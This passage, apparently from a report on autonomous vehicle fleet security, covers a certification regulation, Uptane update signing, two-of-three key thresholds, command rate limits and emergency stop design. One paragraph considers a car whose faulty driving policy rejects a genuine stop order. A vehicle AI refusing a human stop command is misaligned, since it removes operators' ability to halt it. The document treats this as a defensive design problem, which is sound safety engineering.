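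A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing cyber risks. It must then assess the risks of each vehicle type, protect against them, and test the protection. The assessment also covers suppliers. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks, respond to them, and report to the authority at least once a year.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including attacks on the servers behind the vehicles, abuse by staff and compromised updates, so the regulation covers more than the car itself. But it doesn't limit how many vehicles one account or server may command. The list of threats predates most work on fleet learning and doesn't single out poisoned training data. The regulation places its duties on the manufacturer, even when a separate taxi company runs the remote centre.

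A certificate is also limited evidence of security. Japan applies the regulation, so Subaru presumably had a certificate when Curry and Shah got into its portal. The regulation doesn't apply in the United States, and it doesn't cover drones anywhere.

### Splitting authority over updates

A company can arrange its systems so that a single break-in is not enough to install forged software on its vehicles. Uptane, a design for vehicle updates that researchers led by New York University released in 2017, uses two repositories. One contains approved software, signed with keys that the company can keep offline. The other specifies which version each vehicle should get, and its keys have to be online. A vehicle installs an update only if the information from both repositories matches, so an intruder on the online server cannot make it accept forged software.

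The company can also split the offline authority among people. If any of three key holders can sign alone, a thief needs only one key. Suppose each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. Requiring two of the three signatures reduces the chance of a forged update to

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. Requiring all three would reduce it to one in a million, but then a single lost key or a holder on a flight would block an urgent repair. If each holder has a 90% chance of responding within ten minutes, the company can get two signatures in that time 97% of the time, but all three only 73% of the time. Two of three is the better choice for most fleets, provided that the holders don't keep their keys on the same network.

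Security measures can also make it harder to return to an older version. Vehicles should normally reject old software, because an intruder could use it to bring back a flaw that the company has fixed. A company that needs to roll back quickly therefore has to sign the old version again as if it were new. It should prepare and sign that package before each release.

### Limits on commands and the emergency stop

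Commands need a different kind of protection than updates do, because commands take effect within seconds. A rate limit caps how many vehicles can receive a given command each minute. If a false command goes out at *r* vehicles a minute and the company takes *t* minutes to stop it, it reaches at most *rt* vehicles. The same limit slows genuine commands, which take *N*/*r* minutes to reach a fleet of *N* vehicles.

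| Limit | Vehicles reached by a false command in 15 minutes | Time for a genuine stop to reach 3,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a minute | 150 | 5 hours |
| 50 a minute | 750 | 1 hour |
| 200 a minute | 3,000 | 15 minutes |
| None | 3,000 | Seconds |

Whether five hours is acceptable depends on the fault. The average vehicle would wait two and a half hours for the order. A fault that causes 30 dangerous events a day across the fleet would cause about three more in that time. If a bad update caused every car to make one error an hour, the fleet would make 7,500 more errors in the same time.

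A fixed limit is therefore unsafe for an emergency stop. It is better to let one person stop a limited number of vehicles at once, and to let two people acting together remove the limit. The two should be on duty at the same time, so that both are available in an emergency, and they should work in different buildings. Restarting the fleet can require more signatures, because a delay in restarting mostly costs the company money.

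The harm from a false stop order also depends on the type of stop. An order to halt immediately could leave taxis blocking roads across a city, as an accidental stoppage did on some roads in Wuhan. An order to pull over at the next safe place would annoy passengers and fill up kerbs, but most traffic could continue. Companies can make the order to pull over easy to send and protect the order to halt immediately more heavily.

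Vehicles can also reject unsafe commands. A car should not unlock its doors at speed, leave its approved area or stop in a tunnel just because it receives a command with a valid signature. This protection works even when the intruder controls the whole centre. It fails if the intruder can also replace the software that checks the commands, so that software should run on a separate computer with its own update key.

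But a genuine emergency stop is needed most when the ADS is wrong. A car with a faulty policy may calculate that the road is clear and that stopping would be dangerous, and so reject an order meant to protect people from the car. One solution is to let the car choose where to stop but not whether to. It might get 60 seconds to find a safe place, after which the separate computer applies the brakes gently. Drones would need longer, and a choice of landing sites, since they can't simply stop.

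That final step lets the centre send a command that the car cannot refuse, so an intruder would want access to it. The command should require two keys, and each car should accept it only over a channel that carries no other commands. The company should also rehearse a full stop on a quiet night, because the people who hold the keys may take longer to respond than planned.
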